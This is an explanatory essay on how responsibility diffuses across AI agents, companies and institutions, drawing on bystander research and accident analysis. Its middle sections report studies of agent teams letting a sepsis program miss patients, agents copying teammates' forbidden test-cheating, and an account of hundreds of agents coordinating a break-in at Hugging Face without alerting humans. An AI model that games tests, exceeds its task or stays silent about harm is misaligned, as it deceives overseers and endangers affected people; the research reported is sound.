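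The payment company is in a stronger position. It could block the old rule and also choose the new one by refusing only the sales without cash refunds. It would have to see the refund terms of each sale, and the shops would have to lack a good alternative to its service. A cloud company could try the same thing by requiring cash refunds in its contracts, but it might have no practical way to check what its customers' agents agree to.

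If one company restricts how its product can be used, a determined customer may just go elsewhere. Percy and d'Avila Garcez mention a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over who should set the terms for the department's use of Claude, including safeguards against mass surveillance. The dispute put a $200 million contract at risk. Anthropic can refuse to let Claude be used for mass surveillance, but that doesn't let it stop the government from using another company's model.

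Model developers can sometimes direct an outcome they neither chose nor foresaw, once they know about it. OpenAI presumably did not train GPT-4 to keep prices high, yet Fish and colleagues found that agents built on it did so. Without knowing this, a developer could have changed the outcome only by accident or by withdrawing the model. A developer that reads the result can test its next model in simulated markets and train it to compete harder. Ignorance is then no longer much of an excuse, because the developer has both the information and the technical means to change the outcome.

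Lazar, who ties power to effective control, expects power to lie increasingly with AI systems themselves as models become more capable and harder to understand. If developers understand their models as poorly as Percy and d'Avila Garcez say, the sceptic's case would be weaker. But a developer can withdraw or retrain a hosted model without fully understanding it, so poor understanding limits the developer's power to direct much more than its power to block.

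### Models that nobody can recall

Developers have less control over open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies, charge more for them or make their owners install an update. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how companies release AI systems when deciding who should deal with the risks.

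If every shop used an open-weight model, no developer could change the refund rule by changing its model's defaults, because shops could keep the old version. Most shops would still rent computers from a few cloud companies, which could cut off a shop's service but may not even know which model it is running. Publishing the weights therefore removes one of the more precise ways to control shops, but not the cruder one of cutting off their service.

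### Several suppliers, one result

Even a supplier that hosts its own model may not control the result. Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of the shops' agents, and one trains its model to offer cash refunds. If buyers care enough about cash, the shops using that model gain customers and the others may follow. If most buyers look only at the price, the shops using it lose money and may switch to another developer's model. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that did most to raise prices did not earn the most, which suggests that it would be hard to predict which of these would happen.

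Four developers could realistically agree to change their models' defaults. If doing so would change the rule, they would share power over it, as a few large retailers acting together would. It might not, because each shop could still tell its agent to insist on store credit. The developers would then need to forbid that instruction and detect shops that disguised it, and any shop that objected could move to an open-weight model.

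## Why do members of a group fail to prevent harm they can see?

Four AI developers who could together change the refund rule might never do so, because each expects the others to deal with it. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a harm because others could act. It can make power seem to have no holder when several people or companies could have changed the outcome and none tried. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in teams of AI agents.

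### Bystanders

In 1964, the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments as a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. The report, which later research disputes, led Darley and Latané (1968) to test whether people help less when others are present. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, they put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom with other people, whose voices were actually recordings. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out how anyone else was responding.

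Students were slower to get help when they believed that more people were listening:

| Other bystanders | Students who responded before the victim's voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only bystander eventually reported the seizure. Of those who believed there were four other bystanders, 38% had not reported it when the experiment ended after six minutes.

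Darley and Latané suggest that when several people are present, they share the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping, and each can assume that someone else has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still unable to decide whether to help.

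But a victim needs only one person to help. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With five bystanders and a 31% chance for each, this is about 84%, almost the same as the 85% chance with one bystander. The main difference is that help would come later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped.

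In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 real street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, counting even a calming gesture, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and about four intervened. These findings don't contradict the laboratory result, because the footage can't show how many of these people would have helped alone.

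Having more bystanders may help less when they are AI agents than when they are people. The formula assumes that bystanders decide independently, but agents running on the same model may all make the same choice. If five agents always made the same choice, and each had a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acted would still be 31%.

People can also distance themselves from a harm by delegating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting the rolls themselves, but most people cheated when an AI system reported for them and they only had to set how far it should favour profit over accuracy, without telling it to lie.

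### A manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that behave responsibly alone still do so in a team. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Their assigned goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

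No program could catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no mistakes, this would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, the program could treat only 14 people, and half of the patients with sepsis would die.

In one version of the experiment, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a manager agent divided the job among eight coder agents, which could not message one another. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models, and measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases caught.

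Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The drop was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The same model chose to save more patients when it worked alone, so dividing the work led to a choice that a single agent would probably not have made. That choice was not necessarily a mistake, because treating fewer people saves money, which the instructions also asked for.

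The size of the drop was hard to predict. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's team scored 3 points lower than a single agent, the smallest drop this time, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower.

To find out what went wrong in the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it, and had to support each finding with a quotation. An agent that saw the harm might instead say that another agent should fix it, argue that it didn't need fixing, or carry on without comment. Mythos Preview's teams tested the program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed.

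The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explained. If teams do worse because they test, notice and fix less, the gap should be smaller between teams and single agents that did these things to the same extent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for testing, to 16.8 after also adjusting for noticing harm, and to 3.9 after then also adjusting for attempts to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

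That percentage doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, but they did not control which runs included a test or a fix, so something else could have made both a fix and a high score more likely. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not quite statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but a weak one of the recommender results.

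Several obvious remedies failed in the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not help either, and neither did having coders take their concerns to the manager.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders and made one of them the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had authority to change anyone's work. This raised the average safety score by 31.8 points, which put teams above the level of a single agent. The safety lead alone raised it by 26.4 points, though not consistently across models, and the specification alone raised it by 15.2. The specification did not lead agents to test more, so it probably worked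 by making them more cautious about their own parts of the program.

In a third set of tests, an agent in a similar role also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, including some for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Opus 4.1's teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.

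### Going along with the group

An agent may also have the right answer and still accept the group's wrong one. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran 22,500 interactions in which a model had to find an identification code by linking three facts in a long log. Every prompt included a wrong code as a preliminary guess. Some prompts also presented fictional AI systems as real, with the claim that these systems would check the model's answer and had unanimously settled on the wrong code.

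With two imaginary reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one set of problems, though it often cited the evidence for the right answer in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59% at worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong code.

Despite the paper's title, these results mostly show conformity. When the prompt mentioned one reviewer without giving its opinion, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set, where accuracy dropped from 98% to 25%. Darley and Latané's students became steadily less likely to help as the group grew, but the models' accuracy was usually lowest with two reviewers and recovered somewhat with three or five.

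Agents can also learn from one another that breaking a rule is acceptable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

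Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. After seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the team's records still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, and the teammate's code also shows how to cheat. One result supports the first explanation. When lone agents' instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although none had seen anyone cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated among team agents whose instructions omitted that sentence and who had not yet seen a teammate's work. The agents that copied rejected cheats fit the second explanation better, since they had a method but no approval.

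Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by posting warnings. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as officially accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

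Not every model went along with the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. So whether misconduct spreads through a group of agents depends partly on the company that trained the model and on whoever decides what the system accepts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Vaid's honest agents posted warnings because the experiment required it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents could have tried to warn someone about a real break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

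Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried. Some of those that considered it reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one, and some raised the matter with the other agents instead.

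METR relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data, so METR could have overlooked a warning. Even so, reporting was clearly very rare.

The agents could sometimes restrain one another. One considered emailing an outside researcher to ask for data access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. The group could stop an action that one member questioned, but it rarely used ethical objections to limit the attack itself.

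All these agents had one identifiable owner, OpenAI, which chose the models, launched the agents and gave them their tasks. The number of agents made the attack harder to understand, but the power behind it still had an identifiable holder. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied also had a power holder, since whoever set up the team could have appointed a safety lead from the start.

### Diffusion, or keeping to the task?

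Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that an agent in a team lets a harm pass that it would have stopped if it had been working alone. This definition describes behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes in people and in AI agents. Naumov and Tao use the term formally in a theorem, for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented.

Darley and Latané's students seem to have been torn between guilt about doing nothing and fear of looking foolish. A simpler explanation for the coder agents is that they kept to their assigned tasks. The single agent had to build the whole program, while each coder had to build only one part. Companies train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work uninvited could cause harm itself. Some engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed likewise thought of harm as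 belonging to someone else's part of the system, and organisational accidents can happen when every department does its own job.

The failed remedies are some evidence against this simpler explanation. If narrow tasks were the whole problem, telling every coder to look after the whole system should have helped about as much as telling one. It didn't, and the reason may have been that each coder left the job to the others. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because the safety lead's assigned job was to check the whole system, while the other coders also had their own parts to write. A better test would be to give an agent the whole task and tell it, in half of the runs, that eight other agents had the same task. If the agent checked its work less in those runs, the presence of others would be the likely cause.

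The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either explanation well. The agents that said reporting was someone else's job had gone far beyond their own tasks to help the group. Some risked failing those tasks to gather information for other agents, and METR saw no sign that agents were leaving the work to others. They look more like Vaid's agents, which took their standards from what the group did and accepted, than like passive bystanders.

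Asking the agents would probably not settle it either. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of people and pairs of agents make risky choices together and then divide the credit or blame for the results. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents did so less. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing were also less self-serving when dividing credit and blame. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared after the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. The study tested only one model, Llama 3.3, but its results give a reason to doubt that an agent's statements about its responsibility predict what it will do.

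Diffusion of responsibility can only explain inaction by those who could have acted. Any one of Darley and Latané's students could have opened the door and fetched help, and any one coder could have tested the finished program. If one small shop offered cash refunds, the store-credit rule would remain in place, so the shop is not a bystander when it does nothing. A developer is a bystander if it could change the rule alone but waits for the others to do it. If all four developers had to act together, one that felt fully responsible would still have to persuade the other three.

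The remedy that worked best is also harder to apply in an open market. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the manager could give one coder authority over the others' work because they all belonged to the same team. Competing shops have no common manager, and no shop can authorise its agent to rewrite another's refund terms.

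## What explains an accident when no single part failed?

A team of agents can fail to stop a harm because each member leaves it to the others. Some accidents are harder to explain, because nobody saw the harm coming and every person and machine did its job more or less as planned. Sociologists and engineers have studied such accidents since the 1970s, mostly in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft. They have found that even when nobody caused an accident alone, somebody may have been able to prevent it.

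### From broken parts to whole systems

Accident investigators traditionally traced events back to a broken part or an operator's mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this misleading for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow argued that they could not have worked out in time how these small faults combined.

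In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow attributes accidents in which no single part failed to two properties of the system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely spreads to the others within minutes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected systems with both properties to have occasional accidents however careful people were, which is why he called these accidents "normal". Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

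Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns an accident in which a part did fail. Rubber seals in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets let hot gas escape on a cold morning in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying with seals it knew to be flawed. Each time engineers found damaged seals after a flight, they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers who overruled the engineers' last-minute warning were mostly following NASA's procedures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies her idea to AI companies.

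The engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 how competition can produce the same drift. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overload, so it tends to move towards the safety boundary, which people often can't locate until they have crossed it. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The people who planned its design, cargo, crew and timetable had each adapted to their own pressures without seeing how their decisions would combine.

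### How to analyse an accident as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned these ideas into a method. *Engineering a Safer World* sets out her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows why she doesn't start by looking for broken parts. Investigators thought the jolt of the unfolding legs most likely produced a signal that the software mistook for a landing, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as specified.

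Leveson describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers. A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It acts on whatever is below it, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. To analyse a past accident, investigators take roughly these steps:

1. Define the loss, the dangerous state that led to it (the hazard), and the constraint that should have prevented that state.
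2. Draw the controllers, what each one controls, and what feedback it receives.
3. Find each controller's unsafe actions. It may have failed to act, done something harmful, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.
4. Ask why each action seemed reasonable, given what the controller knew and what it was trying to achieve.
5. Look for problems that involve several controllers, such as poor coordination, and recommend changes.

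Engineers use a companion method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for unsafe actions before an accident happens.

### The Flash Crash, step by step

American regulators' findings on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 fit Leveson's method well, although the regulators did not use it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their account at length. The loss fell on people who sold shares at absurd prices. Within 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the prices of moments earlier. Many of these trades came from small investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if a price fell. The hazard was that trading continued when almost nobody was left to buy, and the missing constraint was a rule to stop it in time.

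At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took about 20 minutes.

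Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, and the selling program set its speed by volume alone. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program places orders to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, it places orders to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived.

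E-mini futures fell by about 5% in under five minutes. The fall spread to shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares was down about 9% for the day. E-mini prices had nearly recovered by 3:08 p.m.

Steps three and four of the method then give something like this:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it could seem reasonable |
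|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund company | Let a program sell without a limit on price or time | High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers |
| Fast traders | Quickly resold what they bought | Each firm limited how much it could lose |
| Stock exchanges | Had no common rule to pause a share whose price collapsed | Each exchange managed its own market |
| Regulators | Set the threshold for a market-wide halt too high for this crash to reach | They had designed it after the longer crash of 1987 |

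The futures exchange in Chicago did have a suitable control. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., when buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. E-mini prices stabilised soon after trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The official report gave the mutual fund company's order a central role. The data firm Nanex replied that the selling program never sent orders that would trade immediately at whatever price was available, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. Fast traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000.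 The fast traders' usual behaviour was therefore enough to contribute to the crash.

Prosecutors eventually said that one trader had contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Many economists doubt that his orders mattered much. Sarao wanted to move prices for his own profit, and nobody has shown that he or any other trader intended a market-wide collapse.

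Yet the crash was within human control. In June 2010, the stock exchanges, with regulators' approval, began to pause trading in a large company's shares when the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with limits on how far a share's price could move, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. They had the authority to introduce such limits before the crash.

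### Who answered for the death in Tempe?

When several controllers contribute to an accident, the person closest to it may get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can hold an operator responsible for an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

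On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she looked down for about five seconds and up only a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on another phone.

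The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. When the software determined that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the operator if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars interfered with each other.

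About six months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked the videos of its operators, though the checks it did make over ten months caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. The agency called long lapses of attention a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

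The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. In March 2019, county attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

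Elish's idea only partly fits this case. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had some control. But Uber, not Vasquez, decided how many people sat in the car, when it would brake and how the company checked on operators, and Uber changed all three after the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car in the simulation braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

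Investigators have not yet published a comparable account of the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Press reports put the number of children killed at about 120 or more. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record was out of date. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose headline goes further than the officials did. The military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir,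 which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections. It had not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). How much the software contributed remains unclear, but the US military carried out the strike, so the power behind it has an identifiable holder.

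### Applying the method to AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to AI, mostly to systems that one organisation designs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in how an agent uses its tools, then enforcing rules about where information can flow. Such a rule might stop a shopping agent from telling a seller the buyer's spending limit. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a language model that helps engineers find hazards. The paper treats the model, the programs that check its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

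Investigating an accident among agents with different owners is harder, because each owner has only some of the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agents' tools, and notes that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of what agents with several principals did, which investigators could use to trace the causes of a harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent".

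Perrow's terms also need care when applied to AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* warns of "strong coupling", meaning agents so close and similar that bad behaviour spreads between them. This is nearer to monoculture than to the lack of slack that Perrow describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system requires showing which interactions matter. It adds that dividing responsibility can create useful checks if people have clear roles and the power to intervene.

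Suppose a consumer authority used Leveson's method on the store-credit rule. Its diagram would show that owners control their own agents, a marketplace controls the format of offers, and the authority receives complaints about single shops but no data on refund terms across the market. The authority might find that no controller could change those terms. Following the method, it would then recommend creating one, or giving an existing body the information and power it lacks. This would help show whether nobody had the power to change the terms or somebody had failed to use it.

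But the authority would first have to decide that buyers should be able to get cash back. Airlines, pilots and passengers all agree that planes should not crash, whereas sellers profit from store credit and some buyers may accept it in exchange for lower prices. People can use Leveson's method to work out how to enforce a constraint, but they have to choose the constraint by other means. There may also be nothing to prompt an investigation, because a rule that costs each buyer a few dollars doesn't cause an obvious event like a crash.

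### Does the method explain too much?

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's pessimism early on by studying what they called high-reliability organisations. On US Navy aircraft carriers, crews trained constantly, several people watched for the same dangers, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Serious accidents were rare although the work was complex and fast. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough close calls to favour Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow also expected accidents to be rare, and because critics can always say that an organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable. Whichever side is right, competing shops lack the single captain and common aim that a carrier's crew has.

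Hindsight is a problem for any accident analysis. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical event had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't know it did, and most were unaware of the effect. Sidney Dekker, in his *Field Guide* to investigating human error, recommends reconstructing how the situation looked to people as it unfolded. Leveson's fourth step does something similar. Both methods make investigators fairer to an operator like Vasquez, but investigators still choose which missing controls to list after learning which ones would have helped. Before May 2010, pausing trading in individual shares was one of many precautions that exchanges could have taken against many possible crashes.

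A method that finds fault at every level may leave no one accountable. The NTSB's account of Tempe gave Uber, Arizona and Vasquez each a reason to blame the others. Defenders of these methods reply that explaining an accident and punishing someone for it are separate tasks. The NTSB assigns no blame, and federal law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence when they sue for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes. *AUDITA* would use the same record for both tasks. This is less risky when the evidence comes from agents' logs than when it depends on people's willingness to talk.

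Separating the tasks works only if another institution takes on the second one. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors in Tempe declined to charge Uber and that the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. No court ruled on the decisions that left one person alone in the car.

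## Can accountability be impossible?

Better institutions might have made Uber's managers answer for the death in Tempe. Some philosophers and computer scientists think accountability can also fail because there is nobody who could fairly answer for what happened, and a few have tried to prove this mathematically.

### From many hands to responsibility gaps

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among officials who make government policy together. He did not conclude that nobody is responsible for the results. He wanted citizens to judge each official by what that official did and knew, rather than blame only the person at the top or the government as a whole. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* adds the problem of many causes, in which harm comes from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. Judging people individually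 helps less in these cases, because each may have acted reasonably.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many people build each system, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it could be held responsible, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of software errors. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited the four barriers for machine learning. They noted that blaming bugs and blaming the computer can "see-saw", presumably because a company that can no longer use one excuse can turn to the other.

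Under each of Nissenbaum's barriers, there is still someone who ought to answer for the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, there may be no such person. People normally hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for a machine because one of them can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps changing its own behaviour in use, neither can, and blaming either would be unfair. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems due but no one meets the conditions for it.

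In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias's gap is several problems. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain the decision behind it, no official who has to justify it to the public, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

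Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is less worried about these gaps. He challenges people who do worry to say exactly when one occurs and why it would matter. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise argues that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

Königs's argument is strong when it comes to blame. Plenty of harm is nobody's fault, and a buyer who gets her money back from a compensation fund doesn't need someone to blame. But she may also want someone who can explain the store-credit rule and change it. The absence of such a person is more worrying, because the rule will cost her money again next month.

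*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses whether a person could close a responsibility gap just by declaring that they take responsibility. A shopkeepers' association could do this for the store-credit rule, and buyers would then have someone to question. But unless the association also gained some control over refund terms, it could offer them only explanations and apologies.

### What it takes to have only one responsible party

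If several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. One remedy is to arrange decisions so that only one party is responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, analyzed the drawbacks of doing this. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that two or more agents are responsible in this sense, whether or not anyone felt less obliged to act.

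Their main example is the American veto. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, Congress fails to override, and the bill dies. The president could have made it law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. The example treats Congress as a single agent. If each member counted separately, usually no member could have guaranteed an override, and only the president would be responsible.

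Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out shared responsibility only if it hands the whole decision to one agent at some point. They assume that the agents act one after another and that each sees everything the others have done. With two agents and two possible results, the proof is short. Suppose a marketplace and a payment company take turns to make decisions that settle whether shoppers get cash refunds or store credit. In any game of this kind that must end, if one side cannot force a result, the other side can prevent it. That leaves four possibilities:

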